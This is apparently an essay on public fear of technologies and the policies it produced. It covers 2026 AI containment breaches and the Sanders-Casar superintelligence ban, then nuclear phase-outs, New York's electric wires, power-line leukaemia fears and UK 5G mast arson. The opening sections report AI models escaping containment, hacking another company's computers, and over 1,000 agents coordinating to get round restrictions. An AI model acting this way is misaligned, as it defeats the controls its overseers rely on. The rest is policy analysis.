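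The federal government's first response was mild. Two days after OpenAI revealed the attack, the White House was monitoring the situation (Revell, 2026, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment*). The FBI declined to comment (Combs, 2026, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*). In August the White House finished a framework for testing the most advanced models, but in September CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was voluntary and the public could not read it.

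Pressure for a stronger response came from both parties. In September, Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI (Solender and Curi, 2026, *Scoop*). California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an order to speed up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies. In *Out of Bounds*, a commentary for the think tank CSIS, Mehta (2026) saw deep flaws in both the companies' security and the government's oversight.

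The incidents are better evidence of poor containment than of an approaching catastrophe. The models were breaking into computers because their testers had asked them to, and in Anthropic's cases a human error had given them a way out. But three leading companies had the same kind of failure within a few months, which is hard to dismiss as one firm's bad luck. *OpenAI models autonomously hacked into different AI company* (Rowe, 2026) reports that OpenAI expected such attacks to become more common as models improved.

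### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stronger response, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on 23 September. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill would permanently ban any AI system that outperforms people at most mental tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also halt work on advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules, after which companies would need a charter from the department. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

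The halt would apply to systems trained with 10^25 or more computing operations. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about twice that. The final ban is somewhat narrower than the sponsors first proposed. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary by Sanders and Casar, also covered systems that merely matched people across a broad range of tasks.

The bill's sponsors rely heavily on the summer's incidents. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders's office said that more than 1,000 of OpenAI's AI agents had got on to the internet on their own and worked together to get round their restrictions, and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. It also said that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all promised to stop or pause development if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards, and that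 none had taken meaningful steps to do so. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. One of them, the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, said that the most likely outcome on the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity".

Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that the bill would outlaw AI that people already use. The bill would ban superintelligence and any system with even one "precursor" trait, meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. One of the six listed traits is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and the sponsors' own press release said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". It also said that they can get round restrictions to hack into computers,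 which is another listed trait. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, and the criminal penalties would cover reckless as well as deliberate violations.

This is a strong objection to the bill's wording. A temporary halt to new development is very different from making it a crime to possess a model that businesses have used for months, and people who support a halt may not want to criminalize possession. The sponsors could answer the objection by defining how much research a system must automate before the ban applies.

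Reason's other complaint is weaker. It objects that the bill bans systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done, but governments license nuclear reactors and new medicines on the same basis, to prevent harm before it happens. The AI researcher Gary Marcus makes a more persuasive case against the ban. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he supports a new AI agency and accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years, but he thinks a permanent ban by one country goes too far.

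The bill had not become law by early December and has little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress.

### Fear of a backlash

Some people who take the dangers of AI seriously also fear an excessive response. The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to spread concern about AI with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. But in a 2023 interview with the website UnHerd, he worried that public opinion might swing too far and leave humanity without advanced AI, which he thought would be a tragedy. On this view, a permanent ban would itself be an irreversible loss, because humanity would give up the cures and wealth that AI might produce.

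This worry deserves more weight if bans last. The halt on recombinant DNA research in Cambridge ended after six months, once a citizens' board had studied the evidence. A permanent federal ban with its own department would be harder to undo, because the department's staff and budget would depend on the ban.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued for narrow intervention in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wants governments to begin with simple rules that make companies disclose what they know about their models' dangers, and to add stricter ones if the evidence of danger grows. He thinks heavy rules based on weak evidence would do needless damage and provoke opposition to better ones. But he is open to slowing down if other countries do the same. In February, Sanders's office quoted him as "absolutely in favor of trying" in its release *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce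 AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. Amodei's large financial interest in avoiding a halt is a reason to check his argument carefully, but it doesn't show that he is wrong.

People who think the response is too weak can point to leaded petrol, where officials also waited for better evidence and relied on the industry to produce it. Disclosure rules have a similar weakness, because a company can't disclose a breach it hasn't noticed. Voluntary promises are weaker still. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally.

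The comparison with lead and asbestos has limits, though. Workers were already dying when the early warnings came, and a ban in one country protected its own citizens even if other countries did nothing. The catastrophe that the Sanders bill is meant to prevent has not happened, and an American ban would do much less to prevent it if developers elsewhere carried on, though Americans would still bear the ban's full burden. The bill does direct the government to seek international agreements, and its value depends heavily on whether other countries, above all China, would sign them.

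Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then do the same. Gradual rules like those Amodei prefers would be least useful there, because models might improve faster than Congress could respond. Reason cites an estimate by METR, a non-profit group that evaluates AI, that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-defined tasks, mostly because of AI's contribution to research. That makes Casar's concern more pressing, but it also means a ban would affect work already under way. The existing bill mentions recursive self-improvement once and never defines it, so a narrower law would need to specify how much AI may contribute to developing new models.

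## What the retreat from nuclear power cost

Nuclear power is the best-studied case in which public fear may have led to policies that killed more people than they saved. The accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011 alarmed a public that already dreaded the technology. Many countries then built fewer reactors or closed existing ones, and several groups of economists have tried to count the deaths that resulted.

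The argument that public fear of nuclear power caused deaths has several steps. An accident turns voters against nuclear power, and governments or electricity companies cancel planned reactors or shut working ones. Coal and gas plants then supply more of the electricity. Coal smoke contains fine particles that enter the lungs and bloodstream and cause fatal heart and lung disease. If the new fuel costs more, electricity bills also rise, and some people heat their homes less in winter. Public fear is to blame for these deaths only if it caused the cancellations and closures, which is the hardest step to prove.

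### American orders collapsed before Three Mile Island

*Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983), a study by the US Energy Information Administration, shows that the growth of nuclear power in the United States began to decline several years before the accident at Three Mile Island, which is often blamed for ending it.

| Years | Reactors ordered | Reactors cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| 1972–1974 | 107 | 14 |
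| 1975–1978 | 13 | 38 |
| 1979–1982 | 0 | 48 |

In the early 1970s electricity companies expected peak demand to grow by about 7 per cent a year, which would have required them to double their generating capacity every ten years. The 1973 oil embargo then raised prices and slowed the economy. By the early 1980s they forecast growth of only 1.8 to 4.2 per cent a year. Lower forecasts contributed to about half of the 100 cancellations, and trouble raising money contributed to 44. Companies also cited changing regulations in 37 cases, but never as the only reason.

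Koomey and Hultman (2011), in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause …?*, add that interest rates peaked at around 20 per cent between 1979 and 1981. High rates especially damage projects that take many years to build and earn nothing until they are finished. Electricity companies also had far more capacity than they needed. They usually aim for a margin of 15 to 20 per cent above peak demand, but from 1975 to 1984 the margin was at least 30 per cent. Koomey and Hultman conclude that such pressures together did more than the accident to prevent new orders.

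The Three Mile Island accident still made things worse for nuclear power. Regulators stopped issuing operating licences for ten months and began to require approved evacuation plans. In *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, Poberejsky and Gex (2024) note that companies abandoned 32 reactors during construction between 1980 and 1984, compared with three before the accident. They estimate that without the accident, the United States would have about 200 more reactors today. Their method, synthetic control, builds a weighted average of other countries that resembles the United States before 1979, then uses it to predict what the United States would have done next.

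Poberejsky and Gex calculate that the accident led to 2.3 million premature deaths from air pollution by 2020. This figure assumes that, without the accident, 200 extra reactors would have been built and, based on trends in patents, that reactors would have become about three times as powerful. Nuclear power would then have supplied 94 per cent of American electricity, and the last coal plant would have closed by 2002. The industry received no new orders in the year of the accident and only 13 in the previous four years, so it is hard to believe that it would have grown so much otherwise.

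Cost and public opposition partly overlap as explanations. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) found that nuclear plants cost more to build in American states with stronger environmental politics, while coal plants did not. This suggests that opponents helped make reactors expensive, even before 1979. Reason's *The New Nuclear Energy Revolution* describes a study of seven countries that attributes rising American costs largely to the rules that followed Three Mile Island. But as Koomey and Hultman note, costs also rose in France, Germany and Britain, which had no comparable accident in those years. Some of the new American rules were sensible, since the accident had exposed real faults in equipment and training.

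### Chernobyl and the reactors that nobody built

Chernobyl was a far worse accident. The reactor burned in the open air for about nine days and spread radioactive material across much of Europe, including the sheep-farming hills of Cumbria. In Finland, the share of people who viewed nuclear energy favourably fell from 35 to 22 per cent, and the share who viewed it unfavourably rose from 32 to 44 per cent.

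The preliminary paper *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) compared the growth in reactor numbers before and after the Chernobyl accident in the 34 countries that have ever had a nuclear plant. After the accident, the average country added 0.3 to 0.7 fewer reactors a year, depending on which other influences the calculation allowed for. Most of the slowdown was in 15 democracies, which had 294 of the world's 363 reactors in 1985. Worldwide nuclear capacity kept rising, but more slowly (see also GZERO Media, 2026).

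To estimate the effect on health, Makarin and his co-authors used satellite measurements of particles in the air from 2001 to 2020. When a nuclear plant opened, pollution over the nearest city fell by nearly a fifth. They converted this into a gain in life expectancy and multiplied it by the number of people living nearby, which gave about 816,000 years of life saved per plant. For the number of missing reactors, they used the smallest estimate of the slowdown:

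0.301 reactors a year × 34 countries × 38 years ≈ 389 reactors

Multiplying the two results gives a loss of roughly 318 million years of life. Makarin and colleagues warn against taking this figure literally, partly because their pollution data begin 15 years after the accident.

A larger problem is that the calculation multiplies the number of missing reactors by the benefit of a whole plant, although many plants have two or more reactors. If plants average two reactors, the loss is half as large. Another is that the method assumes reactor numbers would have kept growing at the old rate for 38 years without Chernobyl. It attributes 173 missing American reactors to Chernobyl, with a loss of 141 million years of life, although American companies had ordered no reactors since 1978. The number of American reactors would have stopped rising once the earlier orders were finished, even without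 Chernobyl. Leaving out the United States and halving the rest reduces the total to just under 90 million years. That would still be an enormous loss, but it depends on the same assumption about growth in every other country.

The estimate also leaves out the main benefit of building fewer reactors, a smaller chance of another meltdown, because there have been too few meltdowns for Makarin and colleagues to put a value on it. They found that democracies kept their old reactors running for longer, and older reactors have more accidents. Engineers expect the newest designs to have between 3 and 60 core-damage accidents in 100 million years of operation, compared with about 1,000 for older designs. Perrow distrusted calculations like these, but even if they are too optimistic, opposition to new reactors may have left people living beside older, more dangerous ones.

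Fossil-fuel companies and miners' unions, as well as frightened voters, pushed for these policies. Campaign donations from American fossil-fuel companies rose by about 40 per cent in the first election cycle after Chernobyl. After the accident, but not before it, members of Congress who received more of this money were more likely to vote against nuclear power. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions began to make many more speeches against nuclear power, but they did not talk more about health or clean air in general. Members sponsored by other unions showed no such change.

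The donors and unions fit Kuran and Sunstein's description of availability entrepreneurs, people who publicise a danger for their own purposes. The voting records can't prove that the money changed anyone's mind, since companies may have given more to politicians who were already turning against nuclear power. But the results make it harder to attribute the slowdown to public demand alone.

### Germany's phase-out

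Germany first passed a law to end nuclear power in 2002, nine years before Fukushima. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens set how much electricity each reactor could generate before it had to close, based on a working life of about 32 years. Angela Merkel's government extended these lifetimes in 2010. According to Poberejsky and Gex, it cancelled the extensions three days after the accident at Fukushima began, and within about three months it had committed to closing every reactor by 2022. Eight of the country's 17 reactors never reopened after the spring of 2011.

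Officials made these decisions before anyone had fully investigated the accident, but they were under heavy public pressure. More than 200,000 people marched against nuclear power on 26 March. The next day, Merkel's party lost control of Baden-Württemberg, a state it had governed for 58 years, and the Greens went on to lead its new government. Merkel chose how fast to close the plants, but she was largely returning to a policy that an elected government had already made law.

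*The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) estimates that the closures had a social cost of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by local air pollution. The researchers trained a computer model on hourly power plant records to predict how much each plant would have generated if the closed reactors had stayed open. Comparing the predictions with actual output showed that coal plants and imported electricity had replaced most of the lost nuclear power.

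A higher estimate still circulates. Jarvis and colleagues' 2019 working paper put the cost at about $12 billion a year, and *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020), a Marginal Revolution blog post, quotes the paper's figure of 1,100 extra deaths a year. The published version has a lower total cost, so 1,100 is better treated as an early estimate than an established death toll.

The estimate compares Germany after the closures with a Germany in which the reactors kept running. But if Merkel had never extended the reactors' lives, the 2002 law would have closed the oldest ones within a few years anyway. The cost of Germany's reaction to Fukushima is therefore smaller than the cost of its whole exit from nuclear power. The cost of the whole exit is relevant to whether decades of opposition to nuclear power did more harm than good.

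The government also chose to close nuclear plants before coal plants. It could have closed coal plants while the reactors finished their working lives, but it set 2038 as the final date for coal, 16 years after the deadline for nuclear power. Someone who feared both accidents and air pollution could have supported an exit from nuclear power and still objected to closing the reactors first.

### How bad would an accident have to be?

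Jarvis and colleagues conclude that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the chance or cost of an accident to think the closures worthwhile. A rough calculation shows why. The world's reactors have run for a total of about 20,000 years and have had two accidents of the highest severity, Chernobyl and Fukushima, or one for every 10,000 years of operation. At that rate, the ten reactors Germany had closed by the end of 2017 would together have a 1 in 1,000 chance of such an accident each year.

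The Japanese government has put the cost of the Fukushima accident at more than 20 trillion yen, or very roughly €150 billion. The average yearly loss that Germany avoided would then be:

1/1,000 × €150 billion = €150 million

The closures cost between 20 and 53 times the average yearly loss from nuclear accidents, which would be €150 million if an accident in Germany cost as much as Fukushima. A German accident might have cost much more, because the wind carried most of Fukushima's fallout over the Pacific and Germany has cities on every side. But even if it cost ten times as much as Fukushima, the average yearly loss would be €1.5 billion, half of the lowest estimate for the closures.

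Two accidents are too few to give a reliable rate, and the true rate could be three times higher. If it were, and an accident cost ten times as much as Fukushima, the closures would avoid an expected loss of €4.5 billion a year, which is within the range of what they cost. But the rate in Germany may have been lower, because the country had no reactors of the type that exploded at Chernobyl.

Even an accurate average would not settle how much a country should pay to avoid a catastrophe. Air pollution kills people every year, most of them never identified, while a reactor accident can empty a region for generations. Hinderstein (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, describes a nuclear accident as one "for all time". Chernobyl contaminated 3,110 square kilometres badly enough to require evacuation, according to Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill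 Nuclear Power*. In 1991 Belarus was still spending 22 per cent of its national budget on the consequences.

A country might therefore reasonably give an accident several times the weight that its average cost suggests. If an accident in Germany would have cost ten times as much as Fukushima, a weight of between two and five would be enough to justify the closures. If it would have cost the same as Fukushima, the weight would have to be at least 20. A government that adopted a weight that large would be accepting many deaths from coal to avoid a few from radiation, and it should have to defend that choice openly.

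### Dearer electricity in Japan

Japan's reactors shut down after Fukushima, although the country never passed a law closing them. Reactors there have to stop for regular inspections, and national and local officials did not let most of them restart. By May 2012 none was running. Two operated for about a year from that summer, and the next did not restart until August 2015. For about a decade after the accident, opinion polls showed more people opposed restarts than supported them.

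Checking the reactors was a reasonable response. An official inquiry concluded that people could and should have foreseen and prevented the accident. Fukushima Daiichi had a sea wall only 5.7 metres high, and its backup generators were in basements that flooded. The Onagawa plant was closer to the earthquake and faced waves of similar height, but it stood on higher ground behind better defences and shut down safely. Local people used it as a shelter. This difference was a good reason to inspect every site, but also a reason to reopen the well-protected ones sooner.

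Replacing nuclear power with fossil fuels raised the price of electricity. In *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021) studied how this price rise affected deaths in Japan's 21 largest cities between 2007 and 2014. Before the Fukushima accident, some regions got 44 per cent of their electricity from nuclear power and others got none. Prices therefore rose at different times and by different amounts, such as 38 per cent in the Tokyo region and 15 per cent in Chugoku. This allowed the researchers to compare cities with similar weather but different price rises.

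The researchers found that a 10 per cent rise in price cut household electricity use by about 3 per cent, usually after a delay of up to two months. Most homes in the 21 Japanese cities they studied use electricity for heating, and people cut back more in winter than in summer. One extra day below freezing raised a city's death rate by about 0.7 per cent compared with a mild day, and the effect of cold was greater where electricity had become more expensive. The researchers attribute at least 1,280 deaths in these cities between 2011 and 2014 to higher electricity prices. The cities have 28 per cent of Japan's population, so the same rate across the country would mean more than 4,500 deaths.

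By comparison, one projection puts eventual deaths from Fukushima's radiation at 130. An earlier version of the study, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), stated that the decision to stop nuclear production had probably caused more deaths than the accident.

The national figure is based on the assumption that people in small towns and the countryside responded the same way as people in large cities, although kerosene heaters are more common in the north. Some of the price rise had other causes. Electricity prices rose 14 per cent in Okinawa, which had never used nuclear power, probably because oil prices were high. So some of the deaths would have happened even if the reactors had stayed open. The government could also have prevented some of them by helping older people pay for heating. But the study provides good evidence that a precaution can kill people far from the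 danger it is meant to prevent.

### The people who left Fukushima

The evacuation around Fukushima Daiichi was a separate decision that also caused deaths. The government ordered people to leave the area within 20 km of the plant, and later some places further away where radiation doses might be high. According to the University of Bristol, the government moved 111,000 people. Tens of thousands more left without an order, bringing the total to about 160,000.

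Fukushima prefecture has recorded more than 2,300 "disaster-related deaths", which local panels attribute to the aftermath, from causes such as exhaustion, interrupted medical care and suicide. Some of these deaths were due to the earthquake and tsunami rather than the evacuation. But neighbouring Miyagi, where the tsunami killed several times as many people, has recorded fewer than 1,000 such deaths. This suggests that moving people and keeping them away for years caused much of the difference.

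The evacuation reduced residents' exposure to radiation, so the lack of any known radiation harm among them doesn't by itself show that leaving was unnecessary. Waddington, Thomas and colleagues therefore estimated how much life expectancy people would have lost by staying, in *J-value assessment of relocation measures following the nuclear power plant accidents* (2017). A safety measure's J-value is its cost divided by the most that would be reasonable to spend on the life expectancy gained. A J-value above 1 means that the measure costs too much, and a J-value of 2 means that it costs twice the reasonable maximum.

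By this test, long-term relocation after Chernobyl was worthwhile only for people who would have lost at least nine months of life by staying. South West Nuclear Hub's *Homes should not be abandoned after a big nuclear accident* puts their number at 31,000. The Soviet authorities moved about 335,000 people in two stages. The second stage, which began in 1990, moved 220,000 people and saved each of them three months of life at most. The journal article finds relocation justified for more people, but still unjustified for 75 per cent of those who moved. At Fukushima, it finds relocation unjustified for all 160,000.

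These results apply to long-term or permanent moves, not to the first emergency evacuation. In March 2011 the reactors were out of control, and it made sense for most people nearby to leave for a while, though nursing-home residents needed a slower, better prepared move. The stronger criticism is of how long people stayed away afterward. Four and a half years after the accident, about 85,000 of the people the government had moved still had not returned.

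Officials issued the evacuation orders, but the public helped make them strict. In the spring of 2011, parents in Fukushima protested against a limit of 20 millisieverts a year for schoolchildren, and the government responded by aiming for 1 millisievert at schools. It later adopted the same figure as its long-term clean-up goal. In the Soviet Union, the second relocation followed the publication of contamination maps that the government had kept secret for years. As in Cumbria, earlier secrecy gave people good reason to doubt official reassurances, even correct ones.

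The J-value is also narrow. It compares money with life expectancy, but a family deciding whether to go home also has to consider whether the school and the doctor have returned. *Reply to Kasperski, Kuchinskaya and Josephson on J-value assessment of relocation measures* (2019) defends the method against at least one published critique. A government unsure how much weight to give these concerns could have told residents the likely dose and paid for them either to stay or to leave. That would have respected people who were unwilling to accept even a small risk without forcing everyone else from their homes.

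### The return to nuclear power

By 2026 many governments wanted more nuclear power. *40 years after Chernobyl, Iran War pushes world toward nuclear again* (Isachenkov, 2026) links the latest interest to the war in Iran. More than 30 countries have pledged to work towards tripling the world's nuclear capacity by 2050, and Belgium repealed its phase-out law in 2025. That same year, Japan dropped its official aim of relying less on nuclear power. In January 2026 TEPCO, which ran Fukushima Daiichi, restarted a reactor at another plant, the company's first restart since the Fukushima accident.

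Three Mile Island's undamaged reactor restarted in 1985 and ran until September 2019, although its licence was valid until 2034. Physics Today attributes other American reactor closures to cheap natural gas, slow growth in electricity demand and other causes. Demand is growing again, and the owner plans to restart the reactor to power Microsoft's data centres.

Germany will find it much harder to change course. It closed its last three reactors in April 2023, a few months later than planned because Russia had cut off most of its gas supplies to Germany. Friedrich Merz, who became chancellor in 2025, has called the exit a mistake, but the plants' owners have kept dismantling them. In October 2025 demolition crews blew up the two cooling towers at Gundremmingen, once the country's most powerful nuclear plant.

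## Earlier fears of electric wires, power lines and mobile masts

People have also feared electric wires and mobile phone masts. New Yorkers had good reason to fear electric wires in 1889, because badly insulated ones were killing people. In the 1980s and 1990s, many Americans worried that power lines gave children leukaemia, but the evidence for this was much weaker. In 2020, people in Britain burned phone masts because they falsely believed that 5G mobile networks caused COVID-19.

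### New York's overhead wires

By the late 1880s, telegraph, telephone and lighting companies had hung a tangle of wires above Manhattan. Telegraph and telephone wires carried low voltages, but the wires that powered the arc lamps on the main avenues carried far higher ones. Arc lamps made light by passing a current between two carbon rods. In *The Dangers of Electric Lighting*, published in November 1889, the inventor Thomas Edison explained that each lamp needed 50 volts and that companies usually put 40 lamps on one circuit, which therefore ran at 2,000 volts.

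Weather wore away the insulation, so a lighting wire that touched a telegraph wire could make it deadly several streets away. People on the pavement could not tell which wires were safe. NYC Municipal Archives' *The Electric Grid* describes a report of 19 wires on the roof of City Hall, four of them dead.

An 1884 state law required companies to bury their wires by November 1885, a deadline that proved impossible to meet. The federal circuit court upheld the policy in April 1889, in *Western Union Tel. Co. v. Mayor of City of New York*, but the city still had too few underground conduits.

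Electric wires were killing people. In April 1888 a 15-year-old pedlar called Moses Streiffer was electrocuted when he grabbed a dangling wire on East Broadway. Mandelstam's *Invisible but Essential* quotes a Tribune editorial that called it "almost a pity" that the victim wasn't a millionaire, because a rich man's death might have got the wires buried. In the *Letter from Harold P Brown to Thomas Alva Edison, October 22nd, 1889*, Brown, an engineer, names at least six more recent victims, including a fruit dealer, all killed in New York in about five weeks.

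The last of the six was John Feeks, a lineman for the telegraph company Western Union. On 11 October he climbed a pole near City Hall to untangle some wires. According to Shells and Pebbles' *Wired Fears* (2024), he wore no rubber gloves because telegraph wires were normally harmless, and he didn't know that one of them had touched a lighting wire a few blocks away. He slipped, grabbed a wire and died in front of a lunchtime crowd. More than an hour passed before another lineman went up to remove his body.

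The city's Board of Electrical Control had resolved two days earlier that companies must stop using overhead lighting wires until its expert certified them as safe. On 12 October the mayor, Hugh Grant, ordered the commissioner of public works to take down every badly insulated lighting wire. Two days later, more than 1,000 electric lights went out on the mayor's orders, in what *New York City's First Blackout* (Jonnes, 2004) calls the first blackout in the United States.

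The lighting companies won an injunction that stopped the city from removing most wires without first giving them time to make repairs. An appeal court overturned it later that year in *United States Illuminating Co. v. Grant*. The presiding judge, Van Brunt, wrote that "human life is more sacred than the forms of legal procedure". The companies blamed the board for refusing them permits to repair the wires. Van Brunt replied that they could have asked a court to order the permits but had not tried.

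The judges also limited what the city could do. The commissioner could remove only what was necessary to end the danger, and if a company sued him, he would have to prove that the wires he had cut were a public nuisance. A second judge, Barrett, added that the city could not summarily destroy a whole lighting system if repairs would make it safe. The companies said workmen had already taken down several blocks of sound wire, but the court did not rule on this because the companies had left it out of their formal complaint.

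Workmen then cut down miles of wire. Papers Past's *Electric Lighting*, a newspaper report from February 1890, describes near-darkness at night and preparations to return to gas lamps. The Brush Company, which ran many of the arc lights, dismissed all of its roughly 500 workers. Putting wires underground was also dangerous, because gas leaked from old mains into the new conduits and a spark could ignite it. One explosion threw several tons of pavement into the air and injured people when it fell.

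### Edison's part in the alarm

Edison had a commercial interest in this fear. His company sold low-voltage direct current, while its main competitors sold alternating current, which they could send long distances at high voltage through thin, cheap wires. Brown, who wrote the list of victims, had campaigned against alternating current with help from Edison's company.

Newspapers wanted to hear from Edison after Feeks died. In the *Letter from Joseph Ignatius Constantine Clarke*, a New York journalist who had seen the death told him that it made Edison's views "most opportune". In December, Harper's Weekly warned that a man ringing a doorbell or leaning on a lamp post "might be struck dead any instant". American Heritage's *1889 One Hundred Years Ago* attributes the warning to Alexander Welsh, an assistant to Edison.

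In his own article, Edison cited a record of nearly 100 deaths from high-voltage current and admitted that most of the victims worked for electric or telegraph companies. He was right that high voltage was dangerous and that companies used it to save money on copper and land. But he also wrote that burying the wires would make them more dangerous, and cities have since buried high-voltage cables safely. He wanted to ban alternating current, which almost every public electricity grid now uses. A ban would have removed Edison's competitors and made electricity much more expensive to distribute.

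The risk to ordinary New Yorkers was smaller than the newspapers implied. Four of the six people on Brown's list worked for electric or telegraph companies. If the other two were passers-by and deaths had continued at the same rate all year, about 20 passers-by would have died in a city of 1.5 million, or one for every 75,000 residents.

Even so, switching off the bad wires was not an overreaction. The companies knew how to insulate wires but had failed to do so, and each week of delay put more linemen at risk. Dark streets and gas lamps also caused accidents, but the companies could end the darkness by making repairs. Cutting down sound wires, if it happened, is harder to defend. Some private behaviour that looks foolish also had a reason. Shells and Pebbles recounts that in January 1890 the New York World mocked people who had thrown out their telephones. But Feeks had died from touching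 a telegraph wire that should have been as harmless as a telephone line.

Sullivan (1995), in *Fearing electricity*, argues that New Yorkers wanted the new technology but worried that they couldn't control it, and that most found it impossible to give up. According to the Museum of the City of New York, the agreement to bury the wires came after the great blizzard of March 1888 snapped many of them, and the overhead wires disappeared within a few years. Mandelstam, however, finds that many stayed up for decades, so removal was probably slower away from the busiest streets.

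### Power lines and childhood leukaemia

By the 1970s it was well known that touching a power line could kill. The new fear was that living near one could cause cancer. In 1979 Nancy Wertheimer and Ed Leeper reported that children in Denver with leukaemia or other cancers were more likely than other children to have lived near certain arrangements of power lines. They sorted homes by the type and distance of the wiring outside, as a rough guide to the magnetic field inside, which they did not measure.

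Paul Brodeur, a staff writer at the New Yorker, brought the idea to a much larger audience. In 1989 he published a series of articles and a book, *Currents of Death*, in which he accused industry and government of covering up the danger. The next year he described a group of cancer cases on a short street beside an electrical substation in Guilford, Connecticut.

Cancer clusters like this also occur by chance. If the probability of one on any given street is 1 in 10,000, a country with a million streets would have about 100, even if nothing on those streets caused cancer. Some would be next to substations, and a journalist looking for examples would naturally choose those.

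The National Research Council's *Possible Health Effects of Exposure to Residential Electric And Magnetic Fields* (1997), a review that the US government had requested, draws on Slovic's work to explain why the idea that power lines might cause cancer frightened people. Cancer is especially dreaded, and the reported victims were children. Power companies chose where to put the lines, and nobody could see the fields.

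Physics gave some reason to doubt the danger. X-rays can damage living cells because each packet of their energy is large enough to knock electrons out of atoms. The packets grow with the radiation's frequency, and only frequencies above about 10^15 cycles a second can do this. American household current alternates 60 times a second. The magnetic field directly under an ordinary street line is typically about 0.5 microtesla, a hundredth of the strength of the Earth's field. That comparison offers limited reassurance, because the Earth's field is steady while a power line's keeps reversing and, as the National Research Council points out, nobody knew which feature of a field might matter to health.

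The evidence from patients was also hard to interpret. A researcher who measures the field in a child's bedroom after a diagnosis learns little about the field there several years earlier, when the disease may have begun. Families living beside heavy wiring may differ from other families in income, housing or exposure to traffic fumes, any of which could affect the results.

EMFs.info's *National Academy of Sciences/National Research Council (U.S.), 1997* quotes the committee's conclusion that the evidence did not show the fields to be a hazard to human health. The committee accepted that children in homes near heavy wiring had leukaemia somewhat more often, but nobody had identified the reason.

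That statistical link has never been fully explained. In 2000, researchers who pooled earlier studies found that children living in average magnetic fields of 0.4 microtesla or more had about twice the usual rate of leukaemia. Fewer than one child in 100 lived in fields that strong. Families who agree to take part in such studies may not be typical, which could account for some or all of the difference. The World Health Organization's cancer agency classified the fields as "possibly carcinogenic" in 2002, largely because of these results. However, a pooled analysis of newer studies in 2022 found no clear increase.

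### The price of caution about power lines

Reducing the fields could be cheap or very expensive. A 1989 report for Congress's technology office recommended "prudent avoidance", which meant reducing exposure where the cost was reasonable given what was known. Because fields weaken quickly with distance, a parent could move an electric clock away from a child's bed, and a power company could route a new line away from a school. But burying existing lines and rewiring houses would have been enormously expensive, and the public would have paid for it through electricity bills.

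In 1992 the engineer Keith Florig estimated in the journal *Science* that concern about the fields was costing the United States more than $1 billion a year. If 1 per cent of children lived in strong fields and those fields doubled their risk of leukaemia, the fields would have caused about 25 of the roughly 2,500 cases among American children each year. Spending $1 billion a year to prevent all 25 would have cost roughly $40 million per case. Most children with leukaemia survived by then, so the cost per death prevented would have been even higher.

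By that measure, the expensive precautions were an overreaction unless the true risk was much larger than the later studies found. Officials in 1989 couldn't rule that out, so it made sense to take cheap steps and do more research without first deciding whether Brodeur was right. But prudent avoidance can be hard to explain, and in some experiments advice to take precautions has made people more worried.

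### The attacks on British phone masts

In the spring of 2020, as COVID-19 spread, social media users in Britain shared the claim that 5G was causing the disease. Some said that radio waves weakened the immune system, and others said that the virus was a cover story for radiation sickness. Several celebrities repeated versions of the idea. By early May, the mobile industry had counted 77 arson attacks on masts since the end of March, and many of the masts didn't carry 5G.

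Radio waves can't create or carry a virus, and COVID-19 also spread in countries that had no 5G. British 5G mostly used frequencies of about 3.5 billion cycles a second, nearly 300,000 times too low to knock electrons out of atoms. Strong radio waves can heat the body, so safety limits exist, but heating doesn't cause infectious disease. Scientists still disagree about some possible long-term effects of mobile phones, but that uncertainty didn't make the COVID-19 claim more plausible.

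Unlike the New York wires, the masts became more dangerous only when people attacked them. Officials warned that the attacks had disrupted the emergency services and put lives at risk. One fire damaged a mast that served the temporary Nightingale hospital in Birmingham, when families could often speak to patients only by phone. Northumbria University's *Belief in 5G COVID-19 conspiracy theories linked to violence reveals Northumbria study* cites BBC reports that telecoms engineers had faced harassment, violence and murder threats. Ministers condemned the theory and continued to build the network, and in June a court jailed a man for three years for setting fire to a mast near Liverpool.

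### Belief, anger and support for the fires

In *Pylons ablaze*, Jolley and Paterson (2020) tested whether people who believed the theory were more likely to support the attacks. On 10 April 2020 they surveyed 601 people in Britain through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants rated how much they agreed with five statements, such as that the authorities were hiding the truth about 5G and COVID-19, and how angry they felt at that moment. They then read a short news item about mast fires in Birmingham, Liverpool and Melling, and rated from 1 to 7 how justified the fires were and how likely they would be to do the same.

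The table shows how strongly belief in the theory was correlated with each answer. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rose together perfectly, and 0 would mean they had no such connection.

| Answer | Correlation with belief in the 5G theory |
|---|---|
| The mast fires were justified | 0.53 |
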